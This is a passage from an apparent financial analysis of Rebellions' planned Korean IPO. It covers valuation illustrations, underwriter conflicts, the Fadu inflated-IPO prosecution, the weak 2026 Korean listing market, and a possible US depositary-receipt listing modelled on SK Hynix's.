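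The case is probably a small risk for Rebellions' listing. Rebellions is on the side of the alleged victim, and 28 billion won is less than 1 percent of its March valuation. The Rebel100 also comes from Rebellions' own line of chips rather than Sapeon's, so a leak of Sapeon's designs might not reveal much about it. Still, the exchange considers lawsuits in its review, and Rebellions would have to describe the dispute if it could materially affect the business. Dinotitia has much more to lose, since its founder is a defendant and it is also trying to list.

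The size of KB's early investment mainly determines whether it creates a conflict under Korean rules. The securities industry's underwriting rules generally bar a firm from managing an offering if it owns 5 percent or more of the company, or 10 percent or more together with its affiliates. KB's stake isn't public. At the March valuation, 5 percent would be worth 170 billion won, more than Mirae reportedly invested across all four rounds. KB doesn't appear among the main backers of any round, so its stake is probably within the limit.

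Even if its stake is permitted, KB still has an interest in a high price. Samsung Securities also has a tie to the company, as part of the same business group as Samsung Electronics. JP Morgan is the only one of the three managers with no known link to a shareholder or customer.

The rules offer some protection. Managers can face lawsuits over false or missing information in the registration statement. On Kosdaq, they must also buy 3 percent of the offered shares at the offer price and normally hold them for three months. But this purchase is capped at 1 billion won, which in a 340 billion won offering is 0.3 percent of the shares, too little to make a bank worry much about overpricing.

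Kosdaq's special lock-up for managers covers only shares they have owned for less than six months when the company applies. If KB has held its stake for more than two years, it could also be exempt from the one-month lock-up for professional investors and free to sell on the first day. KB could remove much of the concern by volunteering to hold its shares for at least as long as the founders. The registration statement will show whether it has done so.

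## Setting the price and the date

Once the exchange approves Rebellions' application, the company and its lead managers have to propose a price range for the shares. Managers normally start from a company's yearly profit. Rebellions has none, so they will probably have to start from a profit it hopes to earn several years from now.

### Valuing a company without profits

For a company like this, Korean managers usually work in four steps:

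1. Forecast the net profit for a later year, when the company expects to be earning money.
2. Discount that profit to today's value, because it is both distant and uncertain.
3. Multiply the result by the price-to-earnings ratio of similar listed companies, meaning their market value divided by their yearly profit.
4. Take off an "IPO discount", so that buyers pay less than the managers think the shares are worth.

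Several companies that tried to list in late 2026 relied on such forecasts. NEX-I, which develops cancer drugs, lost 75.4 billion won in the first half of 2026 but expected a net profit of 97.3 billion won in 2030, 성 reported on 1 November. Innovo Therapeutics based its price range on forecast results for 2029.

Rebellions has not published a forecast, so the following figures are only an illustration. They are calculated backward from the March valuation of 3.4 trillion won, assuming a price-to-earnings ratio of 30, a discount of 25 percent a year for three years, and an IPO discount of 25 percent.

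Forecast profit = 3.4 trillion × 1.25³ ÷ (30 × 0.75) ≈ 295 billion won

A profit of 295 billion won in 2030 is worth about 151 billion won in 2027. Thirty times that is 4.53 trillion won, which the IPO discount reduces to 3.4 trillion.

A profit of 295 billion won would be about nine times Rebellions' revenue in 2025. Even at a very good net margin of 25%, the company would need sales of about 1.18 trillion won to earn that much. To reach that level by 2030, its sales would have to slightly more than double every year for five years. At the earlier illustrative price of $20,000 per card, sales of 1.18 trillion won would amount to about 1,270 RebelRacks a year, nearly 13 times the number in the Tokyo plan.

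The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Profit needed for a value of 3.4 trillion won | Value if the forecast stays at 295 billion won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 295 billion won | 3.40 trillion won |
| Price-to-earnings ratio of 20 | 443 billion | 2.27 trillion |
| Price-to-earnings ratio of 40 | 221 billion | 4.53 trillion |
| Yearly discount of 35 percent | 372 billion | 2.70 trillion |
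| Profit arrives a year later | 369 billion | 2.72 trillion |
| IPO discount of 35 percent | 341 billion | 2.95 trillion |

The managers have a lot of freedom over the price-to-earnings ratio, because they choose which companies to compare Rebellions with. Its closest Korean rivals aren't listed, so the managers will have to use foreign chipmakers or Korean companies in related businesses. Choosing companies with an average ratio of 40 instead of 20 would double Rebellions' valuation on the same earnings.

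The 25 percent yearly discount may also be too small. Over three years it roughly halves the forecast profit. An investor who thinks Rebellions has only an even chance of reaching its forecast, and would be worth little if it fell short, would halve the profit for that risk alone and then discount it further for the wait.

The March investors need a valuation above 3.4 trillion won to break even, because a company's value at listing includes the new shares. If new shares make up 10 percent of the total, a listing at 3.4 trillion won would value the existing shares at 3.06 trillion. To match the March price per share, Rebellions would have to list at about 3.78 trillion won, which requires a forecast profit of 328 billion won on the original assumptions. The expected value of 5 trillion won reported by Asia Business Daily would require 434 billion.

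### Comparing price with sales

A price-to-sales ratio divides a company's value by revenue it has already earned, so it doesn't depend on the forecast. The ratios below use the valuations and 2025 revenue that 박 reported in July 2026. A second line for Rebellions uses its March valuation instead.

| Company | Valuation | 2025 revenue | Price-to-sales ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions, July figure | 3.0 trillion won | 32.0 billion won | 94 |
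| Rebellions, March figure | 3.4 trillion | 32.0 billion | 106 |
| FuriosaAI | 3.4 trillion | 5.7 billion | 596 |
| DeepX | 2.85 trillion | 3.3 billion | 864 |

Rebellions has by far the lowest valuation of the three relative to sales. But the other two sell so little that a single order could completely change their ratios. An extra 30 billion won of sales would lower FuriosaAI's ratio from 596 to 95. The comparison also can't show whether 3.4 trillion won is a reasonable price, because private investors set all three valuations and may have been too optimistic about the whole industry.

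Stock market investors have paid similar prices elsewhere. Moore Threads and MetaX, two Chinese designers of graphics processors, listed in Shanghai in December 2025 at about 120 and 56 times their 2024 sales. Moore Threads' shares closed their first day at more than five times the offer price, and MetaX's at nearly eight times. These listings offer only limited support for Rebellions' valuation. US restrictions on exports of Nvidia's best chips leave customers in the large Chinese market with few good alternatives to domestic chips, whereas Korean customers can still buy from Nvidia. The prices are also a year old, and investors have since become more skeptical of AI stocks.

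Rebellions' ratio of valuation to revenue will fall as it sells more. If ai& took all 100 racks in one year at the illustrative price and other sales stayed at their 2025 level, revenue would be about 125 billion won, and a valuation of 3.4 trillion won would be 27 times revenue. That is still high, but an investor who expected a few more years of fast growth could justify it.

### Collecting bids and selling to the public

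Kwon explains in *Due to stock market sluggishness, the IPO market is also 'frozen'* that the company and its lead manager set a proposed price range through a valuation, then fix the final price according to demand from institutional investors. In this second step, called bookbuilding, fund managers and other institutions say how many shares they want and what price they will pay. They can also promise to hold the shares for a period after the listing. The company and its managers study the bids and choose one price for everyone.

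Strong bids usually produce a price at the top of the range. Dongwon Parts, which makes components for chip factories, received institutional bids for 841 times the shares available and chose the top price of 26,500 won, 이투데이 reported on 31 October. NEX-I proposed 10,500 to 13,000 won but had to settle for 8,000. This cut its expected value from as much as 595 billion won to 367 billion, or less than four times its forecast 2030 profit. In the Rebellions illustration, investors pay more than 11 times the forecast. The two multiples needn't match, because drug development and chip design carry different risks, but institutions can discount a distant profit much more heavily than a company's managers do.

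A company can also withdraw if the bids are too low. Adel, which is developing an Alzheimer's drug, did so in November after many institutions bid less than its minimum of 18,000 won.

The number of bids can be misleading. Institutions that expect to receive only a fraction of what they request have a reason to ask for more shares than they want. In August, *경쟁률 1000대 1도 안 통한다···공모주 흥행 공식 '흔들'* (이, 2026) reported that nine of the ten latest Kosdaq listings were trading below their offer prices, although high demand in bookbuilding had been common. Promises to hold the shares are better evidence, because an investor who can't sell for several months has more reason to care about the company's value.

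Managers may also be able to find "cornerstone investors", large buyers who commit before bookbuilding starts to buy shares and hold them for a set time. 노영현 of 뉴스웨이 writes that the system provides short-term stability but warns that it could make raising money harder for smaller companies. Rebellions is large enough to benefit. A commitment from a foreign fund with no existing stake would be particularly useful, because it would be the first clear evidence of the company's value from a buyer with no earlier investment to protect.

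After the company fixes the price, individual investors apply for shares in the public subscription. They usually pay a deposit of half the value of their application, and about a quarter of the offering goes to them. For example, the software company Lablup offered about 41.4 billion won of shares at 19,000 won each, so individuals could buy about 10.4 billion won's worth. They applied for 3.55 times that amount, or about 37 billion won, and paid deposits of 18.4 billion won, according to 이데일리.

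Rebellions would need far more demand than Lablup drew. In an offering of 340 billion won, the quarter set aside for the public would be worth 85 billion won, and applications on the scale of Lablup's would cover only 43 percent of that. Managers normally have to buy any unsold shares. This protects the company's proceeds but leaves the managers with shares they may want to sell soon after the listing.

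### What happened at Fadu

Fadu, a fabless Korean company that designs solid-state drive controllers, gives investors one reason to distrust forecasts from unprofitable chip companies. It listed through Kosdaq's technology route on 7 August 2023, valued at about 1.5 trillion won.

Fadu forecast in its prospectus that revenue would rise from 56.4 billion won in 2022 to about 120 billion in 2023, 371.5 billion in 2024 and 619.5 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Underwriters face class action suit over fraudulent IPO of Fadu* (2023). In November 2023, Fadu disclosed revenue of only 59 million won for the second quarter and about 300 million for the third. Together with 17.6 billion from the first quarter, this came to 15 percent of the forecast for the full year. By mid-November, Fadu's market value had fallen by nearly 40 percent to 914 billion won.

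The second-quarter figure was particularly damaging because that quarter had ended more than five weeks before the shares began trading. Sales had already almost stopped when buyers paid a price based on fast growth.

The consequences spread beyond the company. Investors filed a class action over the offer price, as The Korea Times' *FADU investors lodge class action suit over alleged IPO price inflation* (2024) reported. The Financial Supervisory Service examined whether Fadu had exaggerated its outlook and whether NH Investment & Securities and Korea Investment & Securities, the managers of the sale, had assessed it properly, according to The Korea Times (2024). (Korea Investment is also the manager that Rebellions replaced in August 2026, for a different reason.)

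Asia Economy's *FSS Sends 'Inflated IPO' Controversy Case to Prosecutors* reported that the regulator referred Fadu and NH to prosecutors in December 2024. Investigators also suspected Fadu's management of raising a pre-IPO round in early 2023 while hiding an expected collapse in sales. That would mean private investors were misled too, so a recent private valuation offers stock market buyers little protection if the company has hidden its problems from both.

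Prosecutors indicted the company and three executives on 18 December 2025. They accuse the defendants of hiding a major customer's notice that it was suspending orders and of submitting false documents to explain the sales, according to Asia Economy's *Three Executives of Semiconductor Firm Face Trial Over "Pumped-Up IPO" Allegations*. Financial News (2026) names SK Hynix and SpaceX among the customers that prosecutors say sent notices in 2023.

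The indictment also put Fadu's listing at risk. The exchange concluded from it that Fadu had omitted or misstated important information in its application, and trading stopped for about six weeks. On 2 February 2026 the exchange decided against a full review of whether Fadu should stay listed. The shares rose 29.9 percent the next day, to 27,600 won, Bizhankook reported.

At the first trial hearing, on 18 June 2026, the executives denied the charges. According to 이데일리, they argued that their business targets had not been fanciful. 뉴스핌 reported that the chief executive blamed the slump in the chip industry. No verdict was public by early December. Whether or not the court accepts that explanation, the shortfall badly hurt investors who bought at the offer price.

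After the Fadu affair, the Financial Supervisory Service began requiring companies to disclose provisional sales and profit for the months just before an offering. These disclosures can change the outcome of an offering. The motor maker C&M had based its offer price on its profit in the first half of 2026. On the first day of bookbuilding in November, it disclosed that third-quarter operating profit was 2.7 billion won, 53 percent below the quarterly average for the first half. It withdrew the offering about a week later.

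The January 2025 reform plan also dealt with institutions that buy new shares to sell them immediately. Samil PwC says the plan aims to shift the market from short-term gains toward investment based on value. Under the resulting rules, managers reserve part of the institutional shares for investors who promise to hold them. If too few investors make that promise, the lead manager must buy some of the shares and keep them for six months.

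These rules would make it harder for Rebellions to hide a sudden drop in sales, but they can't make a 2030 forecast reliable. Rebellions shares some of Fadu's weaknesses, including few customers and a valuation that depends on rapid growth. It was valued at 106 times its previous year's sales in March, while Fadu listed at about 27 times. Even Fadu's forecast for its third year, 619.5 billion won, was about half the revenue that Rebellions needs in the illustration. Buyers should therefore look for the latest monthly sales in the registration statement, and for any change in orders from SK Telecom or ai&.

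### The Korean IPO market in 2026

The Korean market was quiet for most of 2026, recovered briefly in September and then became unfavorable for new listings. The table leaves out shell companies and Konex, a small exchange for startups. Its data come from 성 (2026), *'최다 IPO 10월' 하락장 복병⋯'새내기주' 상승 탄력 꺾였다*, and, for November, 윤 (2026), *11월 IPO 공모 줄철회⋯실적 불확실성·몸값 부담 '발목'*.

| Month | New listings or attempts |
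|---|---|
| January | 1 listing |
| February | None |
| March | 7 listings |
| April to June | 2 or 3 listings a month |
| September | 6 listings, with an average first-day gain of 139 percent |
| October | 8 listings, with an average first-day gain of 52 percent |
| November | 9 companies completed bookbuilding, and 6 of them withdrew |

성 attributes the weak first half partly to debate over a ban on "duplicate listings", in which a company whose shares already trade also lists a subsidiary. 송 (2026), in *‘따따상’ 축포도 이젠 옛말…얼어붙은 IPO 시장 [투자360]*, reported in September that more companies had applied to list than in the previous year, but the number that actually listed had not risen. 김 (2026), in *IPO 공모 일정 몰린 4분기···증권사 주관 실적 경쟁 본격화*, reports that the money raised by mid-October was down 52.1 percent from a year earlier.

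Many companies had postponed their offerings and still wanted to finish by December. In early October, *IPO 시장 4분기 '기지개'…AI·로봇 앞세워 22곳 상장 채비* (이, 2026) counted 22 that were aiming to list by the end of the year. But Kospi fell 16.2 percent in October and Kosdaq 15.4 percent, and Kosdaq fell another 10.7 percent between 2 and 26 November.

Brills, which makes modular robot systems, sold its shares before the fall, and Lablup sold during it. The table compares their public subscriptions with that of Youngkwang, an engineering company that listed the day before Lablup. The figures are from 이데일리.

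| Company | Business | Trading began | Applications per share offered | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brills | Robotics | 1 October | 1,676 | 4.9 trillion won |
| Youngkwang | Energy and shipbuilding equipment | 2 November | 685 | 3.3 trillion won |
| Lablup | AI infrastructure software | 3 November | 3.55 | 18.4 billion won |

The weak market explains only part of Lablup's result, because Youngkwang attracted almost 180 times as much in deposits at about the same time. Institutions had also been unenthusiastic. Lablup priced its shares at the bottom of its range, and 성 reported that just after bookbuilding, institutions' promises to hold the shares covered only 2.09 percent.

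Concern about AI spending probably hurt Lablup. The AI cloud company Elice fell 32 percent on its first day of trading, 20 October, two days before Lablup's public subscription opened. 성 attributes the drop to worries about funding for AI development. Rebellions sells to the same kind of data center operators, so Lablup's weak sale is a bad sign for it that outweighs Brills' success. Even so, Intellivix, which sells AI safety systems, gained 244 percent on its first day at the end of October.

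According to 노영현, companies had withdrawn 22 planned listings that year by 24 November, 17 of them during the exchange's review. The other five match the five that 윤 reports withdrew after bookbuilding in November. A sixth company, ANH Structure, withdrew on 26 November. The six had hoped to raise at least 394 billion won in total. A 340 billion won offering by Rebellions would be almost as large as those six offerings combined.

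Institutions disliked two features that Rebellions shares with these companies. The first is dependence on distant forecasts. Adel expected 59.5 percent of its revenue for 2028 to 2030 to come from a drug candidate it had not yet licensed to anyone. ANH Structure, which makes aircraft parts, expected about half of its 2028 sales to come from one project. A forecast for Rebellions that relied on Tokyo buying racks it hasn't yet ordered would have the same weakness.

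The second is reliance on one customer. JNTG, which makes carbon electrodes for energy storage, earned 83.3 percent of its first-half revenue from its largest customer. SFC, a display materials company, made 75.5 percent of its 2025 sales to Samsung Display. 이데일리 had counted SFC among the biggest listings expected in the second half, so neither its size nor a famous customer was enough. Investors will probably ask Rebellions hard questions about SK Telecom.

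Falling share prices also made existing price ranges look expensive. 윤 quotes an industry source's example of a comparable company whose price-to-earnings ratio falls from 10 to 6 after the exchange's review. In the illustration for Rebellions, the same 40 percent drop in the ratio, from 30 to 18, would cut the company's value from 3.4 trillion won to 2.04 trillion.

Ucast, a telecoms equipment maker that began trading on 30 November, failed to sell all the shares in its public subscription. It was the first such failure in almost four years, according to 성 (2026), in *잇따른 상장 철회 속 수요예측⋯데스틴파워·MDS코리아 등 9社 [IPO 돋보기]*. Another 14 companies had scheduled subscriptions for the first 18 days of December. On 6 December 이데일리 reported that the fourth quarter was crowded with listings and withdrawals, and that volatile share prices were keeping companies from getting the valuations they wanted.

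Some of this pressure is seasonal. Innovo Therapeutics also withdrew after bookbuilding, and blamed the weak market and institutions closing their books at the end of the year. It hopes to file a new registration statement in January, 전 reported. If others do the same, early 2027 could be crowded too. Rebellions, which would probably collect bids in May or June, might benefit from coming after them. But better timing won't help much if share prices keep falling.

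### Listing early or waiting

Rebellions plans to list well before its two main Korean rivals. According to 박, FuriosaAI is aiming for the second half of 2028, after it expands production of its second-generation chip, Renegade, and works on a third. DeepX, which was raising 300 to 350 billion won in July, has not set a date and wants to increase sales and break even before it considers listing.

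An investment industry source told 박 that AI chip companies can expect a higher valuation if they list after sales growth or profits become visible. In the illustration, each year that passes with the forecast still on track raises Rebellions' value by 25 percent, or 850 billion won in the first year. That gain would far exceed another operating loss the size of 2025's, which was 120.5 billion won.

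But that 850 billion is a reward for risk, since Rebellions would get it only if the Rebel100 sold as planned. If customers preferred Nvidia's newer chips, a year's delay would reveal the problem before the company had raised money from the public. That gives buyers of the shares a good reason to want Rebellions to wait, and its present owners a reason to sell early.

Listing before FuriosaAI has other advantages. Investors who want shares in a Korean company that specializes in AI inference chips would have few alternatives, which could support Rebellions' share price until FuriosaAI lists. Rebellions would also have more cash for large orders and its next chip, and the funds that invested early could sell their shares. *Rebellions' IPO plan tests market appetite for inference chips* (Wang, 2026) describes the listing as a test of whether enthusiasm for such chips extends from private investors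 to the public. A successful listing would also benefit rivals, though Rebellions would have raised its money first.

With the cash from its March round, Rebellions shouldn't have to accept a poor price in June unless production quickly uses up the money. It can also apply for review on time without committing to sell shares. If the exchange approved the listing in late April, the six-month limit would let Rebellions wait until about late October for better conditions.

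This looks like the best course, even though it could mean missing the first-half target. By autumn, Rebellions could show investors another two quarters of results, and a repeat order from ai& would make Rebellions less dependent on a forecast. The worst option would be to start bookbuilding in a weak market and then withdraw, because low bids would make the March valuation harder to defend in any later private round.

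## Listing in the United States through depositary receipts

황 reported that Park's model for a possible US listing is SK Hynix's sale of depositary receipts. Park spoke in July, two days before those receipts began trading, so he couldn't yet know how well they would do. Rebellions has not announced a date, amount or US exchange for a sale of its own.

### How a receipt works

An American can buy shares in Seoul, but has to trade in won and usually at night. A receipt removes both problems:

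1. The company issues new shares, or an investor buys existing ones in Seoul.
2. A custodian in Korea holds the shares for a US bank, called the depositary.
3. The depositary issues receipts, each of which stands for a fixed number or fraction of a share.
4. Investors trade the receipts in dollars, like any US stock.
5. A holder who wants the Korean share returns the receipt. The depositary cancels it and releases the share.

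The value of a receipt follows from the price in Seoul:

Receipt value = share price in won × shares per receipt ÷ won per dollar

Suppose a Rebellions share trades at 50,000 won, each receipt stands for half a share, and a dollar costs 1,500 won. A receipt is then worth about $16.67. If the dollar rises to 1,600 won, the receipt falls to $15.63 even if the share price in Seoul stays the same. The ratio of shares to receipts is arbitrary, so companies choose one that gives a convenient dollar price.

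Depositary receipts are convenient but have small drawbacks for holders. According to SK Hynix's *Prospectus* (2026), Korean law doesn't treat holders as shareholders, so they have to vote through the depositary, Citibank. Citibank can also charge up to 5 cents per receipt for each of several services, such as issuing or cancelling receipts and paying dividends. A 5-cent fee is about 0.03 percent of a $149 receipt and 0.3 percent of a $16.67 one.

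### Programs with and without new money

Many receipts raise nothing for the company. They only let Americans trade shares that already exist.

| Type | Who sets it up | Where it trades | Raises new money? | Main US filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsponsored | A bank alone | Over the counter, through dealers | No | Form F-6 |
| Level 1 | The company and a bank | Over the counter | No | Form F-6 |
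| Level 2 | The company and a bank | A US exchange | No | Form F-6 and yearly reports |
| Level 3 | The company and a bank | A US exchange | Yes | Forms F-1 and F-6 and yearly reports |

Before July 2026, Americans could buy only unsponsored receipts for SK Hynix shares, which were hard to trade and had done worse than the Seoul shares, according to Fortune (2026). The company's Nasdaq program is at the other extreme. Banco B3's *Descritivo Operacional de Programa Não Patrocinado de Emissão de Certificados de Depósito*, a Brazilian document about the receipts, classifies it as Level 3.

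Park hasn't said which type he has in mind, though following SK Hynix would mean Level 3. If the Korean offering raises enough cash, Level 2 would let Americans invest without diluting existing shareholders. But those shareholders would have to supply the shares, and US investors might see the listing mainly as a way for early backers to sell.

### What US regulators would require

To sell new receipts, Rebellions would have to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The company would describe its business, risks and accounts in Form F-1 and the receipts in Form F-6. The SEC reviews the disclosure but doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment.

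SK Hynix submitted its first F-1 confidentially on 24 March 2026, The Korea Times reported, and began trading 108 days later. Rebellions could also submit its F-1 confidentially, so it may already have done so even though there is no public filing. It would have to publish the form at least 15 days before it began marketing the receipts.

An auditor registered with the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, would have to audit Rebellions' accounts to that body's standards. Rebellions could probably supply two years of audited accounts, rather than the three SK Hynix supplied, because US rules are lighter for "emerging growth companies", which generally have less than about $1.2 billion in yearly revenue. If the firm that audits its 2026 accounts for the Korean listing does not meet the US requirements, another firm might have to audit that year again.

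After listing, Rebellions would file an annual report on Form 20-F within four months of each year-end and report important news on Form 6-K. Starting with the second annual report, managers would have to assess the company's internal financial controls. An emerging growth company can postpone the auditor's opinion on those controls for up to five years. Nasdaq lets foreign companies follow their home country's rules on most board matters, but the audit committee must meet a US standard.

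The biggest change may be the exposure to lawsuits. US investors can sue over a false claim in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and their lawyers often work for a share of any settlement. A company that missed its forecasts as badly as Fadu did would almost certainly face such a suit. SK Hynix notes that US judgments may be hard to enforce in Korea, but that would help Rebellions little because it wants American customers.

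SK Hynix's prospectus also lists the costs of its offering. The last column below illustrates what a $200 million offering by Rebellions might cost, assuming an underwriting fee of 5 to 7 percent, which is common for small US offerings, and half of SK Hynix's professional costs.

| Cost | SK Hynix | Rebellions, illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriting | $257.5 million | $10 to $14 million |
| SEC, Nasdaq and other official fees | $4.7 million | About $0.4 million |
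| Legal, accounting and miscellaneous | $14.75 million | About $7.4 million |
| Total as a share of the money raised | 1.0 percent | 9 to 11 percent |

The professional costs would equal a third of Rebellions' 2025 revenue, and the yearly reports and audits would add to that.

### What SK Hynix did

SK Hynix said in December 2025 that it might list in the US using treasury shares, which are shares it had bought back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Accelerates U.S. Listing... Evolving from K-Memory to Global AI Company*. It issued new shares instead. On 9 July 2026 it sold 177.9 million depositary receipts at $149, each standing for one-tenth of a share. The sale raised $26.5 billion from new shares equal to 2.5 percent of the existing total. The Korea Times' *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026) described it as the largest US debut by a foreign company,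 ahead of Alibaba's.

SK Hynix's share price in Seoul largely determined how much it could raise. The company first hoped to raise 45.45 trillion won, then cut the figure to 43.14 trillion as its shares fell, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix lowers Nasdaq ADR offering to $28 bil* (2026). It raised about 40 trillion. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026) gives a share price in Seoul of 2,425,000 won on 3 July. By 9 July, four trading days later, it was 2,186,000 won, down 10 percent.

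Even so, US buyers paid more than the Seoul price, which was equivalent to $142.13 per receipt on the day of the sale. 이 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 나스닥 흥행, '코리아 디스카운트' 해소 기대감 확산* that demand was more than seven times supply. Three investment firms had also indicated, without committing themselves, that they might buy up to $7 billion of the receipts between them.

SK Hynix plans to spend the money on a chip factory in Yongin, a packaging plant in Cheongju and 11.9 trillion won of lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.

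The receipts closed their first day at $168.01, up 12.8 percent. They have traded above the Seoul shares ever since, and the gap has widened.

| Date in 2026 | Premium over the Seoul shares |
|---|---|
| 9 July (offer price) | 5 percent |
| 10 July (first close) | About 16 percent |
| 13 July | About 37 percent at the peak, then 19 percent |
| Mid-October | About 45 percent |
| 10 November | Almost 50 percent |
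| 13 November | About 48 percent |

The first-day figure is from 김 (2026), *미국선 16% 더 비쌌다”…SK하이닉스, 나스닥서 웃돈 붙은 이유*, and the October figure is from 노 (2026), *美 50% 비싼 SK하이닉스···ADR 프리미엄 언제까지*. The gap jumped to 37 percent mostly because of the time difference between the two markets. The Seoul shares fell 15.4 percent on Monday 13 July while New York was closed, which is enough by itself to widen a 16 percent gap to 37 percent.

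Limits on converting shares into receipts offer a separate explanation for the later premium. Normally, traders would buy shares in Seoul, deposit them, and sell the resulting receipts in New York until the two prices met. But holders can freely turn receipts into shares, while turning shares into receipts requires approval, according to Lee (2026), in *SK hynix ADRs to follow Seoul-listed shares as premium narrows*. Korean rules require the company's consent once deposits exceed the number of shares it originally deposited, and 이데일리's *SK하이닉스 ADR 美서 49% 비싼데…본주 바꿔 팔 수 없는 이유* (2026) reports that the first issue used up the limit.

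Hedge funds can still bet that the gap will narrow by buying shares in Seoul and selling borrowed receipts in New York. *SK海力士美股ADR溢價衝上48% 對沖基金大舉進場套利* (方, 2026) describes one such trade by Trium Capital. The trade is riskier than conversion because the fund loses money if the gap widens further.

Lee (2026), in *Koreans can buy SK hynix shares at home*, reported that some buyers of SK hynix's US depositary receipts were Koreans who could have bought the company's shares for less at home.

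Buyers can also lose money when the premium is high. On 13 November the receipts closed at $132, 11 percent below the offer price. The Seoul shares were worth about $90 per receipt, more than a third less than on the day of the sale. Many Koreans had hoped that the US listing would raise the share price in Seoul. There is no sign of this so far, though fears about AI spending and a falling Kospi could easily have hidden the effect.

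### What carries over to Rebellions

Rebellions would follow almost the same legal route as SK Hynix, with the same forms and the same kind of depositary arrangement. JP Morgan, which is working on Rebellions' Korean offering, was one of the four lead banks on SK Hynix's offering. The restriction on conversion would also apply, so Rebellions' receipts could trade at a premium too if Americans wanted more of them than the company had issued.

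However, Rebellions would profit from a premium only if it sold new receipts while the premium lasted. SK Hynix sold its receipts at 5 percent above the Seoul price and made no extra money from the far larger gap that opened afterwards. To benefit from that gap, SK Hynix would have to issue more receipts, which would also tend to shrink the gap.

Rebellions is too small to match the scale of SK Hynix's listing. SK Hynix had revenue of 97.1 trillion won in 2025, about 3,000 times Rebellions', and made a profit of 42.9 trillion won. If Rebellions sold new shares equal to 2.5 percent of its total at the March valuation, it would raise only about $58 million, too little to support active trading in the receipts. To raise $200 million, it would have to sell new shares equal to about 8.5 percent of its total, soon after the Korean offering had diluted existing shareholders.

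American investors also had a special reason to want shares in SK Hynix, a leading maker of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Rebellions would compete for investors' attention with Nvidia and AMD, which are already listed in the US, and would have to explain why investors should consider it alongside them despite its far lower sales and large losses.

A Korean pricing rule could also cause trouble. A listed company that sells new shares this way generally can't price them more than 10 percent below a recent average of its Seoul price. SK Hynix didn't need a discount, but buyers often demand one from a small, volatile company. If the average were equivalent to $16.67 per receipt, the lowest legal price would be $15. If the shares then dropped 15 percent before the sale, Americans could buy them for less in Seoul, and Rebellions would probably have to wait.

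### Korea first, Korea only or the US first

A Korean company can sell depositary receipts in the United States without being listed in Korea. The game company Gravity, which has no Korean listing, has traded on Nasdaq since 2005. By listing in the US first, Rebellions would reach the largest group of investors who specialize in AI chips and are used to companies that lose money while they grow. It would also avoid the 10 percent limit, which applies to companies already listed in Korea.

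Rebellions is better known in Korea, where its main customers and backers are. Bypassing the Korea Exchange would also be politically awkward for a company with state funding. A US listing would bring higher costs and legal risks before the Rebel100 chip has a sales record. If the chip then sold poorly, Rebellions could face lawsuits in the United States as well as a low share price.

Listing in Korea first also makes a later US sale easier. Managers in New York could start from a price that investors in Seoul had already set, as SK Hynix's did, instead of relying on a forecast for 2030. The receipts would also have some protection against falling far below that price, because a trader could buy cheap receipts, convert them and sell the shares in Seoul. (This works only if both markets are active enough.)

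Rebellions might not need US depositary receipts. US rules let banks sell foreign shares privately to large institutions without SEC registration, so JP Morgan could offer those institutions part of the Korean IPO. Since December 2023, foreign investors have also been able to open Korean trading accounts without first registering with the financial regulator. A US listing would mainly add access to individual investors and to funds that hold only US-listed securities. Rebellions could also use the receipts to pay for American acquisitions or staff, which would help if its planned US expansion went well.

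Investment from index funds is further off. An analyst at KB Securities told Lee that SK Hynix could join the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2027 at the earliest. That index holds 30 of the largest US-listed chip companies, and Rebellions would have to grow a great deal to join it.

Rebellions therefore seems right to list in Korea first. A Korean offering with a private sale to US institutions would provide much of the benefit of a full US listing at a lower cost. A full US listing would make more sense once the company had repeat orders and some American customers.

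Park mentioned Nasdaq again in the interview published on 23 July, but Rebellions has not publicly committed to a US listing since then. If it listed in Korea on 30 June 2027, submitted an F-1 the same day and moved as fast as SK Hynix, its receipts would begin trading in mid-October. It would more likely wait until 2028, when it could show American investors a full year of Rebel100 sales.
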